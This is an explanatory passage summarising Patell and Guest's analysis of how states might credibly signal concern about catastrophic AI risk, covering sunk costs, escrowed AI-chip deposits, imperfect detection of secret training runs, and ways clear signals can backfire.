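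Patell and Guest argue that sunk costs are a poor signal of restraint. An aggressive state has more to gain from avoiding a preventive attack than a peaceful one does, so it will pay at least as much to look peaceful. Sunk costs can fail in the same way as a signal of concern about catastrophe. Suppose a concerned state values a joint slowdown at 20, while an unconcerned one would gain 30 by carrying on while its rival slowed down. The unconcerned state would match any sunk cost that the concerned one was willing to pay. Money that a state would have spent anyway is also a poor signal. Patell and Guest note that research on making AI models follow their developers' instructions may be a weak signal, since governments and companies want that research for their own purposes.

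Patell and Guest find more promise in escrow, where a state deposits something valuable with a third party and loses it if it breaks its word. Suppose each state in the example has to deposit assets worth 40, and tying them up costs 3. The concerned state keeps its word, gets the deposit back and is still 17 better off. The unconcerned state would gain 30 by cheating but lose 43, so it has no reason to try. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips as the deposit. The United States could keep the chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its commitment.

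They also list difficulties with deposits. If the state gets its deposit back on a fixed date, it can wait until then to cheat. A sum that seems large today may be trivial to a country that advanced AI has made far richer. A sufficiently powerful state might also take its deposit back by force. Agreements to limit training face another difficulty, because a secret training run is harder to notice than an attack on another country. If others would detect cheating only half the time, the unconcerned state in the example would expect to lose 23 and gain 30 from cheating, so the deposit would have to exceed 54 to deter it.

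Even a deposit large enough to secure compliance gives only indirect evidence that a state believes the risk is serious. A state unconcerned about catastrophic risk might still see some benefit in a joint slowdown, pay the deposit, and comply for as long as cheating would cost more than complying. This may be enough for a foreign government that mainly wants its rival to keep the agreement, but that government should not expect the rival's help with dangers the agreement doesn't cover.

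A clearer signal can also backfire. Patell and Guest warn that if the United States revised its policy on autonomous weapons to show restraint, adversaries might infer that it knew of new AI capabilities and speed up their own work. A sudden, strict law on loss of control could have the same effect. Foreign officials might believe that the government was frightened, conclude that one of its laboratories had built something powerful, and decide that they had to keep up.
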